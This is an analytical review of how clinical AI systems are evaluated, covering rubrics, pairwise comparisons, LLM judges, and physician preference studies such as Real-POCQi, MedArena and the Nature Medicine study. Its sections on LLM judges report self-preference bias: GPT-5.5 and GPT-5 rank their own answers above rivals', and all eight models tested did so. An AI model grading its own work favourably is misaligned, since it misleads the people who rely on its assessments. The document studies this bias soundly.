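Rubrics replace a general impression with specific questions. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each hospital case, with each criterion worth between -10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric, with negative results set to zero.

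Suppose a rubric for the seizure patient gives 10 points for recommending an MRI, 6 for recommending an EEG, and -8 for starting a drug without a scan. Answers A and B recommend both tests, so each scores 16 out of 16. Answer C recommends neither and scores zero. Answer D starts a drug without a scan and totals -8, which is raised to zero. A vendor would learn from these scores that C should have included an EEG, which a best-worst pick wouldn't reveal. The vendor could also score a new system later without asking clinicians to judge the old ones again. But the rubric gives A and the long-winded B the same score because it has no criterion for brevity, and raising negative totals to zero hides that D is more dangerous than C.

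A better rubric would fix both problems, so it matters who writes it. *RubricBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of paired answers, giving them either a human-written rubric or one they had generated themselves. The models did worse with their own rubrics, and extra computation didn't close the gap. In Nagar and colleagues' study, physicians found 89% of the AI-written criteria relevant, but orthopaedic surgeons accepted only 83%, compared with 94% for family physicians.

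*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* makes the strongest claim against rubrics, that they are substantially less accurate than head-to-head comparison, particularly in fields that need a lot of expertise. The only work it cites for this is a legal study, *JudgmentBench*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, a lawyer either marked three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared the same kind of answers in pairs.

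Legal memos have no answer key, so Yang and colleagues told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write excellent, good and intermediate versions that varied in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Pairwise comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric.

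Yang and colleagues also report a much larger difference between the methods. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. They calculated these figures after pooling all the judgements on each task, about 17 for each pair of quality levels. Pooling that many can turn a modest advantage per judgement into a nearly perfect ranking. An organiser can expect a similar benefit with 17 experts per comparison, but not with two or three.

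Length accounts for much of the advantage. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer was longer and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preference for better answers, beyond what guessing would produce, was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the success rate without the effect of length would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This rough calculation does not correct the rubric scores for length. Yang and colleagues also point out that thorough legal work may need more words, so the length effect may not be entirely bias.

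The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the test. About three-quarters of the time, two answers of different intended quality got the same mark on a criterion. The rubrics rewarded particular legal points, while the researchers had varied more general qualities of the answers. *JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that experts can compare long texts quickly and with some success, but it doesn't establish that comparison is more accurate than a well-made rubric in medicine. Yang and colleagues recommend rubrics where people need to know why one answer is better.

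Nagar and colleagues' results show how rubric scores and clinicians' preferences can differ. Their own model, CLR-voyance-8B, scored 84.9% on the rubrics, and GPT-5 scored 77.8%. In blinded comparisons, orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 86% of the time, but family physicians preferred it only 48% of the time. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, while the family physicians wanted the main recommendation first and fewer unnecessary tests. CLR-voyance also had an advantage on the rubrics because the researchers had trained it to score well on rubrics of this kind.

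### Can language models replace the clinicians?

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many evaluators use an *LLM judge*, a language model that judges outputs instead of a clinician. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* tested LLM judges on Real-POCQi, its collection of 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The last three also judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians, without seeing which system wrote them.

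The comparison used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the five questions about each comparison give 30 pairs, and the average taus can be converted into counts of pairs.

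| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of models | -0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | -0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the other three. Some of that disagreement is minor, since physicians put Claude and Gemini less than one point apart on accuracy, and a judge that reversed them would not clearly be wrong. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with a more careful setup. But GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, and all the judges tended to report larger differences between systems than physicians did.

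A judge that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. Ansari and colleagues separated these explanations by holding the answer fixed. Eight models answered the Real-POCQi questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it:

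self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them near the top, so the gap was only 0.97 places. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

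The bias appeared in the main test even though the judges couldn't see the models' names. Revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Because physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, the study measures how far each model differs from other models, not from clinicians.

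Nagar and colleagues compared the verdicts of five LLM judges with those of clinicians. GPT-5 agreed least with the clinicians in both specialties, and it chose its own answer over CLR-voyance's every time. Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. MedGemma-27B agreed with the orthopaedic surgeons 78% of the time, but its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was -0.03. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance so consistently that a judge could match most of their verdicts by always choosing it. With the family physicians, whose preferences were more mixed, MedGemma's kappa was 0.53 and Qwen3-32B's was 0.64.

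LLM judges seem to work better when they compare answers than when they score them against rubrics. Yang and colleagues tested eight on the legal tasks, and all eight recovered the intended order more often through comparisons. Language models can also make best-worst picks. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, DeepSeek-V3's picks agreed with one human annotator's at a kappa of 0.46, slightly above the 0.39 and 0.40 between pairs of people. But picking out passages from an old survey is a much narrower task than judging medical advice.

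Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. That should reduce the effect of any one model's self-preference, but the panel on Real-POCQi, which combined models from three companies, matched physicians less well than Gemini or Claude did alone. An evaluator who wants to use LLM judges should first have clinicians judge a sample of the same outputs, in the same specialty, and check that the models make the same picks.

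## Which AI systems have clinicians preferred in blinded comparisons?

No published study appears to have asked clinicians to pick the best and worst AI outputs and reported the systems' net preference scores. The nearest evidence comes from one small survey in which physicians ranked three answers and some larger projects in which clinicians compared answers in pairs. In June 2026, physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors, to three general-purpose models. In comparisons from 2025 that didn't include OpenEvidence, clinicians put Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first. Elhassan and colleagues have a much larger dataset, with 26,804 pairwise preferences across 13 models, but they use it mainly to study whether preference is a good guide to safety.

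### Rankings and "best" picks

In the small survey by Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, the rankings convert to net preference scores of +37 for GPT-4.0, +17 for Meta AI and -53 for the physicians who had answered on Reddit. GPT-4.0 scored +45 among the 25 respondents in North America and +41 among the 13 in Africa, but only +9 among the eight in Asia. The researchers report that Meta AI came slightly ahead in Europe and in the Americas (a separate category from North America), but each of those regions had a single respondent, so each lead rests on one physician's three rankings. The human answers did no better among the nine respondents with more than 15 years in practice, scoring -62.

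Some researchers ask only for the best answer. In *How Well Do Different AI Language Models Inform Patients About Radiofrequency Ablation*, vascular surgeons chose the best of several AI answers to each of a series of questions about a treatment for varicose veins. Grok received the largest share of best picks on most questions, and ChatGPT did on the first question. But a net preference score also depends on worst picks, so Grok's could have been close to zero if the surgeons who didn't choose its answers thought they were the worst.

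### How physicians compared OpenEvidence with its rivals

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* is the most detailed recent comparison of named products. Its questions, the Real-POCQi collection, came from more than seven million that physicians submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The researchers excluded questions that might identify a patient, came from the middle of a conversation or were not in English. They also excluded requests for translation, documentation or summaries, so the results don't measure how well these systems write notes.

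From what remained, they sampled 100 questions in each of 36 specialties. Half concerned a particular patient and the rest were general. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. Examples include what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, and how soon after delivery a doctor should repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes. Physicians judged answers to 620 of the 3,600 questions, in 30 specialties.

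OpenEvidence emailed its survey to 12,000 US physicians, and 149 completed it. Each physician received questions from their own specialty. For each question, the software showed answers from two of the four systems, chosen at random, side by side in identical formatting and without names. The general-purpose models could search the web. Physicians could judge up to 18 questions each and completed about eight on average, for a total of 1,156 comparisons.

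The physicians judged every pair on five dimensions, including accuracy and completeness. A verdict of "somewhat better" or "much better" counted as a win, and "about equal" as a tie. The software assigned 100 of the physicians to plain text and 49 to text with citations.

OpenEvidence appeared in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons, while each of the other systems appeared in 508 to 539. The researchers showed OpenEvidence more often to measure its lead over each rival more precisely, then reweighted the results so that every pairing of systems counted equally.

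### What the physicians preferred

These are the win differences for accuracy among physicians who saw plain text. The 95% intervals show roughly how much each score might change with a different sample of questions.

| System | Win difference for accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +18.4 to +30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | -1.5 | -9.3 to +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -2.1 | -9.5 to +5.3 |
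| GPT-5.5 | -21.1 | -29.1 to -13.3 |

OpenEvidence clearly ranked first and GPT-5.5 clearly ranked last. Claude and Gemini were too close to rank against each other. First and last place were the same on the other four dimensions.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | -2.1 | -1.5 | -21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | -13.7 | -19.4 |
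| Source quality | +38.8 | -2.7 | -14.1 | -22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | -8.6 | -18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | -3.8 | -30.2 |

Each row adds up to zero, allowing for rounding, as expected when every pairing has equal weight. Claude matched Gemini on accuracy but scored 17 points lower on clinical usefulness, a difference that matters to a buyer and that an overall preference score would not have shown.

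OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, even though these physicians couldn't see the citations. They may have judged by the guidelines and trials mentioned in the answers. Or physicians who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything, which is called a halo effect. If so, the five scores partly measure the same general impression, and OpenEvidence's lead on all of them is less impressive than five independent leads would be.

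GPT-5.5's low scores also have a possible explanation other than medical knowledge, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

### What lies behind a score of +24.7

On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The remaining 40% or so were ties. OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5, which is its wins minus its losses, was therefore about +30.

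A vendor could report the same verdicts in several ways. OpenEvidence won 45% of the comparisons outright, which could give the false impression that it usually lost. Its win rate is 65% if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, and 75% if ties are dropped. All three figures are correct, but comparing one vendor's 75% with another's 45% would mislead a reader.

OpenEvidence's win rates against the other two systems were even lower, at 40.6% against Gemini and 38.1% against Claude. It still won more often than it lost against both, and its win rates were below 50% only because many comparisons were ties.

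Claude and Gemini scored close to zero because, in head-to-head comparisons, both usually did worse than OpenEvidence and better than GPT-5.5, and these losses and wins roughly cancelled out. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini in only 15.4% of comparisons and Claude in 16.2%. When comparing Gemini with Claude, physicians preferred Gemini's answer 28.5% of the time and Claude's 26.4% of the time, and called the other 45% about equal. Both systems were therefore in the middle of this particular group, and their scores would have been different with other rivals.

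OpenEvidence's +24.7 is also an average over three opponents. Since it led GPT-5.5 by about 30 points, its average lead over Claude and Gemini must have been about 22 points. This estimate is rough because the head-to-head rates cover only plain text according to a figure caption, but combine both displays according to the methods section. A hospital choosing between OpenEvidence and Claude would learn more from their head-to-head result than from the overall score.

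A win difference also gives a narrow win the same weight as a decisive one. The researchers recalculated the scores with "somewhat better" verdicts counted as ties. OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from +24.7 to +9.6, while its clinical usefulness score fell from about +30 to about +20. Physicians apparently saw mostly modest differences in accuracy and larger ones in how much an answer would help them treat a patient.

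Claude's accuracy score rose from -1.5 to +2.8 under the stricter rule. Claude had slightly more decisive wins than decisive losses, although the score's interval still included zero. GPT-5.5 again had the lowest score, at -12.6.

### How much the lead depends on the set-up

OpenEvidence stayed ahead in every variation the researchers tried, but the size of its lead changed a great deal.

| Dimension | Plain text | Text with citations | HealthBench questions |
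|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 | +14.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +46.2 | +24.7 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | +59.3 | +27.6 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +59.7 | +25.3 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 | +18.8 |

OpenEvidence's score for verification more than doubled when physicians could see citations, while Claude's fell from -8.6 to -34.0. The simplest explanation is that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's references. But citations might also have helped its regular users recognise its answers, which could explain why its scores rose even for accuracy and completeness. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

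The researchers also collected 389 comparisons on 187 questions from HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark whose questions didn't come from OpenEvidence users. OpenEvidence was again the only system with a positive score on all five dimensions. Its accuracy score was +14.1, with an interval from +3.3 to +25.3. This wide interval overlaps the one for the main result, so chance may account for some of the drop from that result. A product tuned to its own users' questions would also plausibly have a smaller advantage on other questions.

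Familiarity may also have helped OpenEvidence. With both displays combined, its accuracy score was +33.8 among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and +22.6 among those without one. Physicians without an account may be fairer judges, but they also preferred it by a wide margin.

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion that same month, reporting in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models did better than specialised clinical tools, including OpenEvidence. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence replied that the medical benchmarks in the study were unreliable, partly because of contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

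That objection doesn't apply to the part of the study in which 12 physicians from one institution rated answers to questions that clinicians had asked an enterprise version of ChatGPT. The physicians scored each answer by itself on a four-point scale. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* suggests that doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions, which could give each product an advantage on questions from its own users. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench. The disagreement may be due as much to the number of physicians, their specialties and the use of ratings instead of comparisons.

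All the systems in both studies are now several months old, and the companies behind the general-purpose models have since released newer ones. The June result is good evidence that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers at the time, but a buyer would need to repeat the comparison with current versions.

### MedArena's ranking from 2025

On MedArena, clinicians ask a question and judge the answers from two randomly chosen models. They can then have two new models answer the same question. US clinicians prove their identity with a licence-linked identification number or an account on Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Clinicians elsewhere must also give credentials, but the site doesn't verify those credentials.

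A doctor who judges answers to her own question about a patient knows what she needed, whereas a physician in the Real-POCQi comparison had to imagine why a stranger asked. The drawback is that each model answers different questions. Random assignment should even this out over many comparisons, but not necessarily over a few.

Between early March and 1 November 2025, Wu and colleagues collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians. More than 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. The platform offered 12 models, which make 66 possible pairings, so each pairing received about 24 preferences on average, compared with more than 190 for each of the six pairings in the Real-POCQi comparison.

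Wu and colleagues ranked the models by Bradley-Terry rating. Their table covers ten models and leaves out two that had too little data.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093 to 1173 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074 to 1138 | 53% |
| Perplexity Sonar Large | 1021 | 983 to 1064 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959 to 1056 | 41% |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955 to 1040 | 35% |
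| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939 to 1041 | 38% |
| o1 | 981 | 934 to 1033 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899 to 1008 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812 to 921 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541 to 943 | 20% |

If these ratings follow the usual chess convention, in which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking should beat GPT-4o in about 54% of comparisons that don't end in a tie, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 82%. The data don't clearly separate the top two models, and the intervals from third place to eighth all overlap. The safest reading is that clinicians liked two models best, liked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably Gemini 1.5 Flash least, and showed no clear preference among the rest.

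The paper's abstract also places Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top three, although the table omits it. It was added to the platform a month after the others and received fewer verdicts. Wu and colleagues write that the model wasn't significantly better than its predecessor.

Readers can't convert the table into win differences because it gives win rates but not loss rates. Eight of the ten models won fewer than half of their comparisons, which suggests that "tie" and "neither" count in the denominator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 23% of its comparisons, so its win difference could be -17 if it lost 40% of them or -47 if it lost 70%.

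The leading model also varied by specialty, but there was very little data. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking won 85 of 132 comparisons in general internal medicine and 20 of 27 in cardiology. GPT-4o did best on questions about medical images, winning 16 of 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in neurology with 8 wins in 13 comparisons, a result that one or two different verdicts could have changed.

This ranking is now only of historical interest, because every model in it has much stronger successors and it includes no specialised clinical tools, which Wu and colleagues had no way to query automatically. A company's place in the ranking also doesn't predict how well its later models do. OpenAI's GPT-4o came second on MedArena, but physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the bottom in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.8 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy a year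 later.

### The reasons clinicians gave

The reasons clinicians gave for their preferences on MedArena may be less dated than the ranking. Clinicians mentioned depth and detail most often overall and accuracy second, but the reasons varied with the task. For documentation and other practical requests, 75% of the reasons concerned depth and detail. For explanations meant for patients, 60% concerned clear presentation. These percentages come from small subsets of an already small number of comments, but the pattern is plausible, since a template for a patient's history needs to be complete and an explanation for a frightened family needs to be short.

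References mattered less than Wu and colleagues had expected, making up only about 10% of the reasons clinicians gave. Some clinicians did check them, and one noticed that a model had cited a reference that didn't exist. Another would have preferred an answer if it had given its sources. Clinicians didn't always want more detail. One called a long answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted only a brief reply about cardiac causes.

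The comments on accuracy tend to be the most specific, particularly those about microscope images. One clinician wrote that both models had misidentified a slide of brain tissue. The first named the right organ but the wrong disease, and the second identified the tissue as liver. Without MedArena's "neither" button, the first model would probably have been recorded as the winner despite its wrong diagnosis.

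## Can one vendor's score be compared with another's?

Readers can compare two vendors' scores if the same clinicians judged both systems on the same cases and against the same rivals. They usually can't compare scores from separate studies, because a net preference score only measures how a system compares with the rivals in its own study. With different rivals, the score can move by 100 points even if the system's answers and the clinicians' opinions stay the same.

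### How rivals change a score

Suppose half the clinicians rank three systems in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them B, A, C. A gets half the best picks and no worst picks, so it scores +50. B also scores +50, and C, which everyone puts last, scores -100.

Now the organiser replaces C with a new system, D, which everyone puts first. Half the clinicians rank the systems D, A, B and the other half rank them D, B, A. System A's answers and every clinician's opinion of them are unchanged, but A now scores -50 because it never comes first and comes last half the time.

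Suppose instead that the organiser keeps A, B and C and adds a fourth system, E, which every clinician picks as the worst. C's score then rises from -100 to 0, although every clinician still prefers both A and B to C.

| Systems in the set | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +50 | +50 | -100 | – | – |
| A, B, D | -50 | -50 | – | +100 | – |
| A, B, C, E | +50 | +50 | 0 | – | -100 |

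A vendor with a mediocre product could therefore improve its score by having a worse one added to the comparison. The gap between two systems can also change. A leads C by 150 points without E and by 50 with it. Judging the outputs in pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. C's average win difference would rise from -100 to -33 when E joined, and A's would rise from +50 to +67.

The same thing happens with real verdicts. In the Real-POCQi comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about -2 on accuracy. Without OpenEvidence in the group, the same physicians' verdicts would give the two models an average score of about +8.

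### Ways to make scores comparable

The most reliable way to compare vendors' scores is to have every system answer the same cases at about the same time and have the same clinicians judge them all. But a vendor added later needs a new round of judging, and adding it changes every other vendor's score.

Head-to-head results avoid that problem. In the invented example, half the clinicians prefer A to B whichever other systems are present, so the win difference between the two is always zero. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* includes a table of each system's win rate against every other, so a hospital choosing between two products can look at that pair alone. An organiser using best-worst picks can make a similar table by counting how often the picks place one system above another. For each pair, the table should also give the number of cases in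 which the picks don't show which system ranked higher.

If two evaluations have to be separate, they can share reference outputs. Each organiser uses the same cases, adds the same saved answers, perhaps written by a physician or an older model, and reports how often each product beats them. If vendor X's system beats the reference answers at odds of 3 to 1 and vendor Y's beats them at 2 to 1, then under the Bradley-Terry model X should beat Y at 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. This works only if the two groups of clinicians have similar preferences. The reference answers also have to win sometimes, because two products that always beat them could still differ greatly in quality. The organisers need to save the text of the reference answers, since a product can change while keeping its name.

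### Two studies that disagree about OpenEvidence

The *Nature Medicine* study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues ranked OpenEvidence below the general-purpose models. The Real-POCQi study, published two weeks later, ranked it above them. Vishwanath and colleagues used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench and 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. They also tested UpToDate Expert AI, a rival clinical tool, and added Google's AI-generated search summaries for the hospital queries. The first two columns of results below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last comes from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

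| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Only the hospital queries involved human judges. Twelve clinicians rated answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without seeing which system had written them, and three clinicians rated each answer. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the three general models refused between 1% and 3%, so UpToDate's average may partly reflect how often it refused to answer.

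The two studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | NYU Langone's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Latest OpenEvidence version | February 2026 | June 2026 |
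| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | Automated |
| Judges | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians |
| Judges matched to questions by specialty | Not reported | Yes |
| Measure | Each answer rated from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |

### What the critics and reviewers objected to

The peer reviewers raised some of the strongest objections before publication. The first version of the paper included no human judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers to HealthBench, which OpenAI had also created, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the top performers. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and added that the general models might have been trained on the public test questions.

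Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the hospital queries, which had never been public, and by replacing GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models come from different companies, but they were also the general models under test, so a weaker form of the circularity remained. The reviewer wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench to be supplementary, which is a sensible way to read the study.

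The reviewer also thought it unfair to test the clinical tools through a browser and the general models through an API, which lets software send questions automatically. Websites may shorten or reformat answers. The researchers agreed that this could affect the results but said the clinical tools had no public API. Oermann told STAT News that his team had to enter every query by hand (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

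After publication, OpenEvidence complained about contamination and said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. Kucharski quotes its example of an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. The company also complained that the researchers hadn't explained how they chose the hospital queries. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that it wrote to the journal to call for a retraction and a public apology. UpToDate criticised the sample as limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the 100 queries were typical.

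OpenEvidence's objection to MedQA is reasonable, but the company also uses such tests in its own publicity. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company's new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA in September 2026, three months after the dispute began. OpenEvidence released three new production models at the same time, so both studies describe versions that doctors may no longer be using.

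### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The hospital queries were private, so contamination cannot explain the results. A few harsh raters cannot explain them either, because all 12 clinicians individually ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

The reversal may have happened because OpenEvidence improved between February and June. Neither study can show whether it did, because the company doesn't publish version numbers and nobody compared the February answers with the June ones. Newer versions of the general models don't explain the reversal, since better rivals should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to win in June.

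The switch from ratings to comparisons probably isn't the whole explanation. TechTarget reports that the general models did better on most individual hospital queries as well as on average, so counting wins instead of averaging ratings would probably have produced the same order. But a clinician who sees two answers side by side may notice an omission that is easier to miss when reading one answer alone.

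Both teams point to the source of the questions. According to Palmer, Oermann said that NYU's clinicians asked short questions, while the questions in the Real-POCQi study, which Jean Feng led, were far longer. That may be true on average, but the 20 sample questions in Feng's paper are each a single sentence or phrase.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the type of question can matter. Ten systems answered Chinese-language cases, and an AI grader marked the answers against rubrics written by physicians. OpenEvidence came seventh on 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question, but first on 365 cases built around a full laboratory report, where the system had to work out the problem for itself. The laboratory-report prompts were about seven times as long, which fits Oermann's remark about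 length. However, the rubrics for the two sets also rewarded different things, and these were rubric scores, not clinicians' preferences.

Yet the two studies' results also differed on HealthBench questions, where OpenEvidence trailed the general models in the *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues but led them in Feng's. Each team drew its own sample and tested different versions, but the more obvious difference is how they judged the answers. Vishwanath's team had language models mark them against HealthBench's rubrics, while Feng's team had physicians compare them.

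Clinicians also judged the hospital queries in the *Nature Medicine* study, so the results there need another explanation. Presentation may be part of it. OpenEvidence rated lowest on clarity, at 2.84 out of 4, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If its overall rating of 3.24 is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. That is closer to Claude's overall 3.52 but still below it, so clarity probably explains only part of the gap. Feng's team collected OpenEvidence's answers through an API to avoid the formatting problems and cut-off text that copying from a web page can cause, and displayed every system's answers in the same format.

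The judges' expertise could also matter. A cardiologist reading about a heart drug may value details that a clinician from another field finds confusing. The published results can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of presentation, OpenEvidence's updates and the source of the hospital queries, because all four changed together.

A better-designed test could separate several of them. Researchers could take questions from both sources, collect all the systems' answers in the same week, and have specialists and non-specialists judge those answers. Half of each group would rate the answers one at a time, and half would compare them in pairs. Feng's team has released its questions, answers and verdicts, so another group could begin by having new clinicians rate those answers one at a time.

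### What vendors contributed to the evidence

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the Real-POCQi study, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey, and paid the respondents. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, and that they published their preprint less than two weeks later.

The researchers declare no affiliation with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions help protect the analysis from bias, but they can't ensure that the questions represent what doctors ask elsewhere or correct for who chose to respond. Among physicians who received the email, only 1.6% of those with OpenEvidence accounts and 1.0% of those without completed the survey. OpenEvidence's smaller lead on HealthBench questions is also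 a reason to treat its accuracy score of +24.7 as a favourable estimate.

The *Nature Medicine* study also raises questions about its researchers' interests. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence says the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's procedures. The study was first submitted on 1 December 2025, so it wasn't a quick response to a recent refusal, but an earlier refusal could have played a part. The paper also suggests that hospitals develop their own language models, and a hospital doing so would have an interest in that conclusion.

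Vendors can also influence research by deciding who gets access. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company would grant API access case by case, provided it could be "very vocal" in advising researchers on their methods. Doximity, the professional network for doctors, also plans to be selective about access. MedArena could not include specialised clinical tools because it lacked automated access to them.

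Doximity has published two comparisons of its own, and its chatbot, DoxGPT, won both. In *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians who had never used DoxGPT put their own clinical questions to it and to another tool of their choice, then said which had answered better. *Resident Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) used the same method with doctors in training.

| | Physicians | Residents |
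|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,315 | 4,688 |
| Chose DoxGPT | 61% | 69% |
| Chose OpenEvidence | 26% | 24% |
| Chose ChatGPT | 10% | 6% |
| Found DoxGPT "much" or "far" better | 24% | 29% |
| Found the other tool "much" or "far" better | 10% | 7% |

In its summary, Doximity says that doctors favoured DoxGPT over its nearest competitor, OpenEvidence, by 61% to 26%. This isn't a head-to-head result, because DoxGPT took part in all 1,315 comparisons, while OpenEvidence took part only when the physician chose it as the rival. The report doesn't give the number of times that happened. If physicians chose OpenEvidence in 80% of comparisons, it won about a third of its contests with DoxGPT. If they chose it in 50%, it won 52% and narrowly beat DoxGPT. The same problem affects the 69% to 24% result among residents.

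The participants also knew which product they were using, and their reasons for preferring DoxGPT included faster responses and the absence of full-screen banner ads. Those are legitimate reasons to choose a product, but a blinded comparison of outputs would exclude them. Doximity paid the participants and acknowledges that payment, familiarity and interface differences may have affected the results.

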